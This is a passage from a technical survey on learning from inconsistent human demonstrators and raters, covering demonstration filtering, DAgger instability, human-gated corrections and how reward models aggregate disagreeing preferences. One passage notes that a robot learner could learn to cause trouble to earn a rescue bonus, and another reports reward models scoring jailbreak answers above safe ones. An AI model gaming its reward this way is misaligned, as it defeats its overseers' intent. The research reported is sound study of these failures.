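The researchers also tried a mixture of two bell curves, one for each operator, and a network with memory, but neither solved the problem. On Square, adding the least compatible operator's data lowered the mixture's success rate from 23.3% to 10.0% and the memory network's from 30.7% to 10.7%, so the benefit of memory in robomimic was not reliable.

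### Measuring compatibility

Gandhi and colleagues turned this idea into a score for every recorded action. They trained five networks on the original demonstrations and used them to estimate two quantities. One is the action's likelihood, which they measured by the squared difference between the action and the policy's prediction. The other is the situation's novelty, measured by how much the five networks' predictions vary. With e for the squared difference, the score M is

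M = 1 − min(e/λ, 1) if the novelty is below η

M = 1 otherwise

On Square, λ was 0.4 and η was 0.05. In a familiar situation, an action with e = 0.1 scores 0.75, and one with e = 0.4 or more scores 0. In an unfamiliar situation, every action scores 1, because any information there is useful. The researchers set both thresholds using a demonstration they already knew was incompatible.

This score measures agreement with the first operator, not quality. It penalizes someone who corrects the first operator's bad habit, and it accepts a clumsy action if the situation is new.

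The next table shows success rates in percent before and after the researchers removed incompatible actions from the new data. Operator 1 is the original operator in the two nut tasks, but all four operators are new in the hammer task.

| Source of new data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 → 61.0 | 26.7 → 32.0 | 38.0 → 39.7 |
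| Operator 2 | 40.3 → 42.0 | 22.0 → 26.7 | 33.3 → 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 → 42.7 | 17.3 → 18.0 | 8.0 → 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 → 37.3 | 7.3 → 13.3 | 4.0 → 4.0 |

Filtering usually helped. For the least compatible operator on the two nut tasks, it brought the policy back to about its original level, so the extra demonstrations had contributed almost nothing. It did not fix the hammer policy when the extra demonstrations came from operators 3 and 4.

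### Showing people where they deviated

Filtering wastes people's work, so Gandhi and colleagues built an interface that helps users give compatible demonstrations. A new user first watches five examples based on the original operator's data. While the user demonstrates the task, an indicator turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the actions score zero, the system rejects the demonstration. It then replays the three worst stretches and shows a similar demonstration by the original operator.

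Sixteen people took part in the round-nut study, half with the interface and half without. Four people did the hammer task, and another four taught a real robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. Both groups of four worked first without the interface and then with it. The table gives the average success rate of the retrained policies in percent.

| Task | Base policy | Without the interface | With the interface |
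|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Hammer | 24.7 | 20.8 | 31.8 |
| Fried egg | 60 | 30 | 85 |

The egg result is striking, but it comes from four people who had already practiced before they used the interface. The round-nut study had a smaller effect but a better design, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups. Six of the eight people with the interface improved on the base policy, compared with one of the eight without it.

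Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards left the round-nut average at 9.7%, so the interface must have changed how people moved. In the egg task, the original operator tilted the pan forward, while unguided users also tilted it sideways and finished faster. With the interface, users slowed toward the original operator's pace, which suggests they were adopting that operator's style rather than simply becoming more efficient.

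### Choosing demonstrations automatically

Since then, researchers have developed many ways to select demonstrations from large collections. Among other categories, *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that score a demonstration's own properties from methods that estimate its usefulness for a particular policy or task. The first kind requires little computation. For instance, *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, without training a policy.

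Scoring each motion separately may reveal little about conflict between demonstrations, because a smooth pass to the left of the post and a smooth pass to the right would both score well. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based only on actions miss the structural defects that make policies worse. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) points out that researchers tend to check whether a score finds bad demonstrations but not whether removing them improves the policy.

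*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. Its method, Cupid, runs a trained policy on the task and estimates how each demonstration affected the results. This is the right thing to estimate, but doing so requires a working policy and many trials.

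Consistency also depends on what the robot can observe. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) makes this point about people who control robot hands through a display. If an operator always waits for an on-screen cue that the policy never receives, this regular habit will look like random hesitation. The cue is hidden context, and filtering for operators who behave consistently would not reveal the problem.

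### Large robot models

Large models learn from far more demonstrations, but these come from far more people. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data from a collection of over a million demonstrations on one type of robot. They regard differences in path as meaningful strategies and differences in speed mostly as noise. If two people move along the same path at different speeds, a chunk of fixed length covers more of the path for the faster person. The learner then has two different targets for the same observation.

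Shi and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the usual speed from the camera images, and stretched or compressed the recorded motions to match. This raised the average score on four tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as 2.5 times more pre-training data would have. The method deliberately averages people's speeds, which is usually safe because a medium speed still completes the task. It wouldn't work for a task like table tennis, where speed matters.

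Another approach is to keep the differences and label them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that has about 5 billion parameters. During training, the model receives each demonstration's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. Developers can then ask for fast, high-quality behavior without mistakes when the robot is working.

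To test the labels, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts, and on the full set. The models kept improving as the data grew if they had labels, whereas more data could make them worse if they didn't. Scale alone did not solve the problem, even in a large flow-based model, but scale combined with some of the missing context did. The experiment mainly concerns good and bad demonstrations, though, and a quality score of 5 would not indicate whether the car should pass the post on the left or the right.

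### When variety helps

Many roboticists want more variety in demonstrations. A policy trained only on expert demonstrations tends to fail in unfamiliar situations, and *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* argues that ordinary users contribute useful strategies as well as unsteady control. Learning more than one way to do a task also helps when one way is obstructed. A robot that can turn a block only clockwise will fail if an obstacle is in the way, even though its training data included counterclockwise turns.

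Variety matters more when another program chooses among the policy's suggestions. Chew Chia and colleagues simulated a robot unloading a truck and recorded several possible actions from the same situation. In one example with four possible grasps, ten samples from a policy trained on this data included three of the grasps, while ten from a conventionally trained policy all used the same one. The more varied policy did much better when a search picked the best of several samples, and it also succeeded more often on single attempts. Recording data this way requires a simulator that can return to the same state, or a planner that can propose several actions without moving anything.

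Much of the evidence that variety helps concerns different situations rather than different behavior in the same situation. Shi and colleagues' model scored 0.46 after training on a full range of tasks and scenes, but 0.33 after training on the same amount of data with a narrow range of scenes. By contrast, *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) reports that small differences in grip, speed and incidental movement need not help and may slow learning.

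Even useful alternatives matter only at some points in a task. *MARS Policy* (2026) keeps several modes open at ambiguous decision points and makes the policy nearly deterministic elsewhere, which speeds up learning. With this approach, the car would choose a side well before the post and then stay on it.

The case for consistency is therefore strongest when a small new batch of demonstrations covers familiar situations, the learner can't tell the strategies apart, and the robot gets only one attempt. Variety is more useful when it covers new situations, or when the robot can recognize a strategy, commit to it, and switch to another if it fails.

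Both arguments assume that people don't care which strategy the robot uses. Gandhi and colleagues give the counterexample of people who prefer to pour the milk before the cereal. If the first operator poured the cereal first, the researchers' interface would mark every milk-first demonstration as incompatible and steer the people giving them toward the other order. The data would become more consistent because it no longer included one group's preference.

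## Corrections given while the learner acts

Even compatible demonstrations leave a policy open to covariate shift, because good demonstrators rarely make mistakes and so rarely show how to recover from them. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, give the example of a car that learns from people who drive safely along the middle of a road. If the car drifts toward the edge, nothing in its training data shows how to get back.

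Failing to recover from mistakes can greatly increase a policy's error. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a policy errs in 1% of the situations that the demonstrations cover. On average, it gets one step wrong if it recovers immediately from each mistake, but about 37 if it never recovers. In the worst case, the error of a policy trained by behavior cloning grows with the square of the task's length.

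### How DAgger works

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects labels in the situations that the learner itself reaches. It works as follows:

1. A supervisor demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. The learner attempts the task with its current policy and records every situation it reaches.
3. The supervisor labels each of these situations with the action that the learner should have taken.
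4. The developer adds the labels to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far, with equal weight for every example.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 until the policy is good enough.

If the car drifts toward the edge in one round, the next policy learns from labels that steer it back. Under suitable assumptions, the error then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. *Physical AI* cautions that these assumptions include a policy that can fit the labels in the situations it visits, and that the theory does not guarantee good performance from limited data.

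### Labeling someone else's mistakes

A person steering a robot sees the effect of each movement and adjusts the next one, whereas someone labeling a recording has to imagine what each suggested movement would have done. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how much this difference matters.

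Their robot had to push one object away from a cluster of four on a table. Ten students who knew robotics but not the learning algorithms each gave 20 demonstrations with an Xbox controller. Each student then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labeled 40 of the robot's attempts in two rounds of 20. To label an attempt, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved.

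Every student produced two policies, each trained on 60 trajectories. The researchers tested each policy from 30 new starting positions. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on retroactive labels about 40%.

Afterwards, five of the students gave five more demonstrations each and tried to reproduce their own movements in the labeling interface. The correlation between the labels and the movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students were labeling their own driving, so the robot's strange mistakes can't explain the mismatch. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation, though, because the researchers did not measure how well people could repeat their movements with the controller.

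### Inconsistent labels or harder situations

Laskey and colleagues offer a second explanation for the lower success rate. The robot's failures led to situations that required complicated maneuvers, such as backing up or quickly changing direction, and these may be harder to learn. On held-out trajectories, the policies trained with retroactive labels had larger rotation errors than the others, and they missed the correct translation by an average of 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm.

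These errors don't show which of the two explanations is right, because erratic labels are hard to predict even in easy situations. The simulations are more useful here, since a program played the supervisor and the researchers could vary one thing at a time.

In one simulation, a robot crossed a small grid while avoiding penalty squares. When the researchers randomized each label with probability 0.3, DAgger and plain demonstrations both still reached the supervisor's level, though they needed more data. Random mistakes alone would therefore not have caused a lasting gap between the methods. The students' errors may have been biased in particular directions, or 60 trajectories may have been too few to average them out.

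In another simulation, a perfect supervisor taught a robot to reach a target on a plane. The robot was four times as heavy in one region as in the other, so each region required a different rule, but the learner could represent only one linear rule. The supervisor's demonstrations stayed in the light region, and a learner trained on them matched the supervisor. DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, and the supervisor's labels there were added to the training data. The learner then had to fit one rule to both regions and never matched the supervisor.

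A more flexible policy can avoid this compromise, but flexibility also reduces the need for DAgger. On the grid, DAgger did better than demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear classifier, but about the same when it was a deep decision tree.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can fail even with unlimited data. In their example, the learner makes three choices between left and right but can only learn "always left" or "always right". "Always left" is better, but a quarter of the time a slip at the first step sends the learner to the right-hand side, where it should go right both times. The supervisor's labels are therefore left, left, left on a normal run and left, right, right after a slip.

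A learner trained only on demonstrations sees five times as many "left" labels as "right" ones and learns to always go left. Suppose instead that DAgger starts from one demonstration that contains a slip. Two of the three labels are "right", so the learner goes right. It now reaches the right-hand side on every run, and the supervisor again answers left, right, right, so "right" stays in the majority. This happens 25% of the time with a single initial demonstration, even though every label is correct. More initial demonstrations can make it much rarer.

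### Divergence with a consistent expert

A learner can also get steadily worse while a consistent expert corrects it. Cheng and Boots (2018) show this in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* for AggreVaTe, a generalization of DAgger that accounts for how serious each mistake is.

In their example, the policy is a single number x, which the learner uses as its action at both steps. The learner starts in situation 0, and its first action takes it to situation θx, where θ is a property of the task. The expert always chooses an action equal to the current situation. Only the second action counts toward the loss, which is the square of its distance from the expert's choice. The best policy is x = 0, because it keeps the learner in situation 0, where the expert also chooses 0.

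Suppose θ is 10 and the learner starts slightly off, at x = 1. It reaches situation 10, the expert correctly gives the label 10, and the learner retrains to x = 10. That takes it to situation 100, where the expert gives the label 100. The average of 10 and 100 is 55, so x becomes 55. The next label is 550, and the average of all three labels is 220. In general,

next x = θ × the average of all earlier values of x

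| θ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 55 | 220 | 715 | about 4 trillion |

At θ = 10, the first round of correct labels raises the cost from 81 to 8,100. This happens because the policy's actions don't depend on its situation, in a task where small changes have large effects. A learner that could observe its situation would copy the expert's rule. Plain DAgger would also count the label at the first step, which is always 0. This would halve the multiplier to 5, but x would still grow without limit.

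### The stability constant

Cheng and Boots call θ the stability constant and define it for other problems as

θ = β / α

α measures how sharply the training loss curves upward around the best policy for a fixed set of situations. β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when a new policy leads to new situations. Lee and colleagues give a helpful way to read the ratio. If the learner's policy moves by one unit, the best policy for the resulting situations moves by at most θ units.

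When θ is below 1, the target moves less than the learner does, and Cheng and Boots proved that the policies settle. When θ is above 1, the target can move more than the learner does, as in the example, though not in every problem. DAgger's original guarantee still holds, but it is weaker, ensuring only that a good policy appears somewhere in the sequence. At θ = 10, the first policy is the best, but developers often keep the last.

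Lee and colleagues found similar instability in simulated control tasks. In one, the learner pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and a program with a fixed rule supplied the labels. DAgger settled near the supervisor's performance when the pushes were weak, but when they were five times as strong, its performance jumped up and down from round to round, which the researchers call chattering. A simulated two-legged walker behaved the same way when they made its movements more forceful. If the supervisors had been human, a developer might have blamed the oscillation on their changing standards.

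The researchers estimate the stability constant as the distance the best policy moved between two rounds divided by the distance the learner's policy moved. This ratio would be harder to interpret with human supervisors because the best policy also moves when people change their labels. A high ratio could come from the task, the people or both.

### Stabilizing the loop

Regularization can bring the stability constant below 1. Cheng and Boots add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the expert's actions in situations the expert would reach. The penalty increases the curvature of the loss and reduces the constant to θ/(1 + λ), so any λ above θ − 1 is enough. In the two-step example, the expert stays at 0 and the penalty is λx². With θ = 10 and λ = 19, each new x is half the average of the earlier ones, as in the first row of the table.

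A developer can add such a penalty by keeping ordinary demonstrations in the dataset and giving them enough weight. This does little harm if one policy can fit both the demonstrations and the corrections. Otherwise, the extra weight makes the learner worse at recovering from its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues used a different penalty, which keeps the policy's parameters small and grows automatically when the estimated constant is high. It reduced chattering in the pole and walker tasks. It also steadied a simulated one-legged hopper, but the hopper then traveled a shorter distance on average. A strong enough penalty will make almost any learner stable because it prevents the learner from learning much.

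As another safeguard, the original DAgger let the expert take some of the actions while the learner collected data. Cheng and Boots show that this also helps stabilize learning, but with θ = 2 and a task of 100 steps, their condition for convergence would require the expert to take more than 99% of the actions.

### Static and dynamic regret

Researchers use two versions of regret to describe how well such a loop is working. Let fₙ(π) be the average loss of policy π in the situations that the learner reached in round n, and let πₙ be the policy it used in that round. Then

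static regret = Σ fₙ(πₙ) − min over π of Σ fₙ(π)

dynamic regret = Σ fₙ(πₙ) − Σ min over π of fₙ(π)

Static regret, the measure already used for follow-the-leader, compares the learner with the best single policy for all rounds. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for each round, so it is at least as large. Lee and colleagues describe a car that follows lanes well but avoids collisions badly. Its static regret can be low if no single policy would have done much better across all the situations in training. For its dynamic regret to be low, the car would have to do nearly as well as possible in the situations it currently meets.

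Neither measure guarantees a good policy, as the left-right example shows. Once the learner always goes right, it misses one of the three labels on each run. Its dynamic regret is zero from then on, because always going left would miss two of those same three labels. Yet a learner that always went left would make half as many mistakes on its own runs. Lee and colleagues can rule out this problem when the stability constant is below 1 and the loss is smooth and curved, because only one policy is then the best response to the situations it creates.

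### A supervisor who improves

So far the expert's rule has been fixed, but a person new to a robot's controls will probably give better corrections with practice. DAgger keeps the old labels in its dataset, so the learner continues to train on that person's early mistakes. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) worked out how much harm this can do.

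They judge every round by the labels that the final supervisor would have given, although the learner received only the labels of the time. If the loss is the squared distance between actions, then

regret by the final standard ≤ ordinary regret + 4δ Σ dᵢ

Ordinary regret uses the labels the learner actually received. The distance dᵢ is the average gap between the supervisor's actions in round i and those the final supervisor would have chosen in the same situations. The constant δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. The formula holds for both static and dynamic regret.

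The next table shows the added term for actions between −1 and 1, so that δ = 2.

| Supervisor's gap in round i | Total after 1,000 rounds | Per round | Total after 100,000 rounds | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 60 | 0.06 | 97 | 0.001 |
| 1/√i | 494 | 0.49 | 5,048 | 0.05 |
| Alternates between 0 and 2 | 8,000 | 8 | 800,000 | 8 |

If the gap shrinks as 1/i, the distances sum to only about ln N + 0.58 after N rounds, so a supervisor who improves this quickly does little lasting harm. Even with the slower improvement in the second row, the average harm per round goes to zero. But if a supervisor alternates forever between −1 and +1, the sum grows in proportion to N.

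A large upper bound does not prove that the learner will fail. The bound of 8 points per round in the last row is uninformative, because the squared distance between two actions in this range can't exceed 4. A learner that averages the alternating labels settles near 0 and loses about 1 point per round by either standard.

The bound can overestimate the loss by even more. Suppose the supervisor alternates between +1 and −1 for 1,000 rounds and finally decides on 0. Her labels were always 1 away from this final standard, so the bound again adds 8 points per round. But if the learner starts at 0 and keeps a running average of the labels, its total loss over all 1,000 rounds is about 1.2 by the final standard. The bound is too high because it adds up the sizes of the errors regardless of direction, even though opposite errors cancel out in the average.

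The theorem requires the supervisor to settle, but she could settle on a bad habit. The requirement may also be hard to meet if her corrections depend on the learner's recent behavior, because she might not settle until the learner does. Balakrishna and colleagues tested their approach with a planning program that improved as it gathered data. The learner kept up with the program in simulation and on a surgical robot, but the experiments did not include a person who learned, got tired or changed their mind.

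### Taking over from the robot

Many roboticists now avoid retroactive labels, which *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes as especially difficult for people to give in manipulation tasks. They often use human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) instead. In the version that *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies to folding clothes, a person watches the robot, takes full control when something goes wrong, steers it back to a workable position and then returns control. The robot learns from the actions the person took while in control.

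Correcting a learner while it acts lets supervisors see the effects of their corrections, but they must also decide when to correct as well as how. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress or was losing it, even though its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times.

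A supervisor might let an action pass, then correct the same action a minute later, after a long stall. If the policy's input covers only the present situation, it leaves out the stall that prompted the correction. This inconsistency also makes a supervisor's silence weak evidence of approval.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections scored lower than full demonstrations from the same kind of supervisors. The corrections often differed from what the trained robot eventually did, even though both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers think people were sometimes following another strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. They scored the corrections using a value function from a separately trained policy, which may have underrated good corrections that followed a different strategy.

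They propose treating corrections as suggestions. During reinforcement learning, their method gives the robot a bonus for actions that a person took, and only lightly imitates those actions. In a test with four people and two simulated tasks, this worked better than HG-DAgger. An ordinary learning algorithm would also credit the bonus to the actions that led to the person's takeover, so the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. The researchers prevent this by estimating future rewards without the bonus.

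### When poor corrections accumulate

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a small hook, with human operators correcting it as it worked. The operators moved similarly when picking up the knot, but their movements varied widely near the hook, where the task required precision. With HG-DAgger, the robot learned quickly at first, but its success rate then fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered the data.

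The researchers' own method reached a stable 100% after an hour. It imitates people closely where their actions are consistent and relies more on trial and error where they vary. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency, because their method, unlike HG-DAgger, also received a signal when the robot succeeded. A test on a different task, closing a trash bin, is more informative. With the same success signal but a fixed weight on imitation, the robot again learned quickly, but its performance later declined as poor corrections accumulated.

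Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 63%, with a lower confidence limit of 40%, while their method stayed around 74%. The comparison included only two operators, so it is weak evidence about how much skill matters in general.

When a person takes over, the robot may jump abruptly from its own motion to the person's, and *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that such jumps can make the policy worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which deals with a fleet of robots, leaves the start of each intervention out of the training targets.

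Developers often treat a falling rate of intervention as a sign of progress. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience corrected a robot learning to hang mugs, over three rounds of 25 attempts each. The cumulative share of human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These declines suggest that the method can work with different people, but the rate would also fall if the operators became more tolerant of mistakes. A separate count of unaided successes would show whether the robot had improved.

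Ordinary users are likely to be less consistent than trained operators. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) argues that interactive imitation works well only with consistent interventions, which average drivers can't be expected to provide. There is little direct evidence on the cumulative effect of ordinary users' corrections. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 non-experts corrected a robot before and after a round of training, but the researchers trained it on expert data so that every participant would face the same robot.

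### Corrections for language agents

Language models that carry out long tasks have the same problem as the drifting car, because an early mistake changes everything that follows. Recent versions of DAgger for these agents use a stronger model as the supervisor. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a software task and an expert model takes over at a random turn. The expert's input includes the earlier steps but doesn't indicate that another model wrote them.

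*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes the student's and teacher's turns within a task and trains the student on the teacher's labels. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of a set of software tasks, more than some published systems twice its size. These results support DAgger's idea of training on situations that the student reaches. They provide no evidence about inconsistent people, because the teacher was a model, which can label thousands of the student's mistakes without getting tired or having to imagine how the controls would have felt.

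## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent two opinions of that answer the way a robot policy can represent two routes around a post. Developers who train it on comparisons from many people are therefore also deciding, often without noticing, how to combine those people's opinions.

### Hidden context

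*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns from people who disagree. In its model, the value of an answer a is u(a, z), where z is hidden context, which could be the identity or income of the person judging, the instructions that person followed, the day of the week or a momentary lapse. The model therefore covers disagreement, self-contradiction and random error. In each comparison, a person with a particular z picks the answer with the higher value. The reward model learns only how often each answer wins across all values of z.

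### Why the scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted under the Bradley-Terry assumption ranks answers by Borda count, which is a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

B(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

Suppose a chatbot can give a long, medium or short answer to a question, and developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers. Fifty-five percent of users like the long answer best and the short one least. The other 45% like the medium answer best and the long one least.

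| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Short | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers the long answer to either alternative, but the medium answer gets the highest score because nobody likes it least.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any score can reduce it further, which requires that for every answer a

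average over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = B(a)

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for the answer, and the right side is its actual win rate. In the example, the scores predict that the medium answer will beat the long one 63% of the time and the short one 82% of the time. The actual rates are 45% and 100%. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 72.5%, as the actual rates do. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same competitors, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

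### The theorem's conditions

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a fixed way of sampling the answers to compare, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

Sampling matters because an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. If developers draw both answers in each comparison independently, the medium answer scores highest only if short answers make up more than 10% of the draws. Otherwise the long answer scores highest, even though users' preferences are the same. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that these copies can shift the other answers' scores. They describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide which answers count as similar.

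Real reward models also can't score every answer independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features can give the lower score to an answer everyone prefers when other comparisons have more influence on the same weights. Large neural networks are much more flexible, but similar failures exist for some richer models.

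Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The voting rule then becomes a count of how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. The long answer wins both of its contests, so it would now get the highest score. The same opinions can thus favor either answer, depending on whether developers take this majority vote, which they may regard as routine data cleaning.

### When a minority cares more

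Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much they value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users, most of whom have high incomes, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The values in this table are illustrative.

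| Content | Value to the 80% with high incomes | Value to the 20% with low incomes | Mean value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid information | 0.9 | 10 | 2.72 | 20% |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The other content scores about 1.4 points higher, although the aid information is worth more than three times as much on average. Reinforcement learning would then train the chatbot to leave out the aid information.

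This outcome requires high-income users to act reliably on a difference of 0.1. If each user instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on these values, high-income users would pick the aid information 47.5% of the time because they hardly care which they get, and low-income users would pick it almost every time. It would win 58% of comparisons and get the higher score. Indecision can therefore reveal how strongly people feel. Real choices probably fall between these two cases, since the participants in the kidney experiment wavered most when the two patients were closely matched but were still fairly consistent.

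Noisy choices don't always protect a minority. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of users gain 1 from an answer and the other 30% lose more than that. If the loss is 10, the answer's mean value is −2.3, but it wins 51% of comparisons. It still wins 51% if the loss is 1,000, because the minority already rejects it almost every time when the loss is 10.

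Aouad and colleagues also derived a formula for each user's influence on the fitted scores, assuming that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. If the typical difference in value between two answers is 1 for one user and 100 for another, the second user cares 100 times as much but has only about twice the influence. The formula implies a ceiling on influence, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that a model would ignore people with extremely strong preferences altogether.

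Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the scores do rank answers by mean value if people's departures from the mean are independent from one answer to another and follow the same distribution for each, with some mild restrictions on its shape. Careless errors plausibly meet this condition, but the aid information doesn't, because it divides users much more than the other content does. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

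### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. For each answer, the reward model estimates a distribution of scores. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A wide spread is a sign that something other than the text affected people's judgments. A second version estimates probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

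r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

An r² of 1 means that the text accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower values indicate more hidden context.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. People chose the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the instruction behind each label. The researchers also collected answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and counted how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

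| Training labels | r², bell curve | r², evenly spaced scores | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Both versions gave their lowest r² for the combined labels, which revealed the mixture. But a single r² is hard to interpret, because the evenly spaced version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, the same value that the bell-curve version gave for the mixture. A developer would need to compare r² with its value on similar data from a single set of instructions. Even then, a low r² could come from careless raters as well as from conflicting goals.

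The estimated spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes answers that some people might strongly dislike. With evenly spaced scores, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. They tested only the reward models, so these are not jailbreak rates for a trained chatbot. This scoring rule suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety better than a conflict between two groups' needs, because it would also penalize the aid information, whose value users disagree about.

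### How reinforcement learning magnifies a small lead

A reward model turns an 80/20 split into a modest difference in scores, but the trained policy need not give the two answers in those proportions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the best policy under the usual RLHF objective gives them with odds of

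(p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

provided the reference model was equally likely to give either. Here τ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes odds of about a million to one.

The policy magnifies any lead in the scores, even if the leading answer is not the one most users prefer. In the example with three lengths, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 would give the medium answer about 200 times as often as the long one, although 55% of users prefer the long one.

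Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two terms so that developers can control the variety of answers separately. One setting would reproduce the 80/20 split, but in their tests less extreme settings worked better. They suspect noise is part of the reason. In HH-RLHF, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and if many of those disagreements are mistakes, favoring the majority removes errors, as it did for the chess models trained on weak players.

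### Distortion

How much value can developers lose by training on comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, scale every user's values to lie between 0 and 1 and define

distortion = best achievable average value / average value the method achieves

Distortion describes a method's worst case over all possible populations of users, assuming unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

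They assume that each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference between the two answers' values multiplied by a constant β. The larger β is, the more decisively people choose. If people pick the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6.

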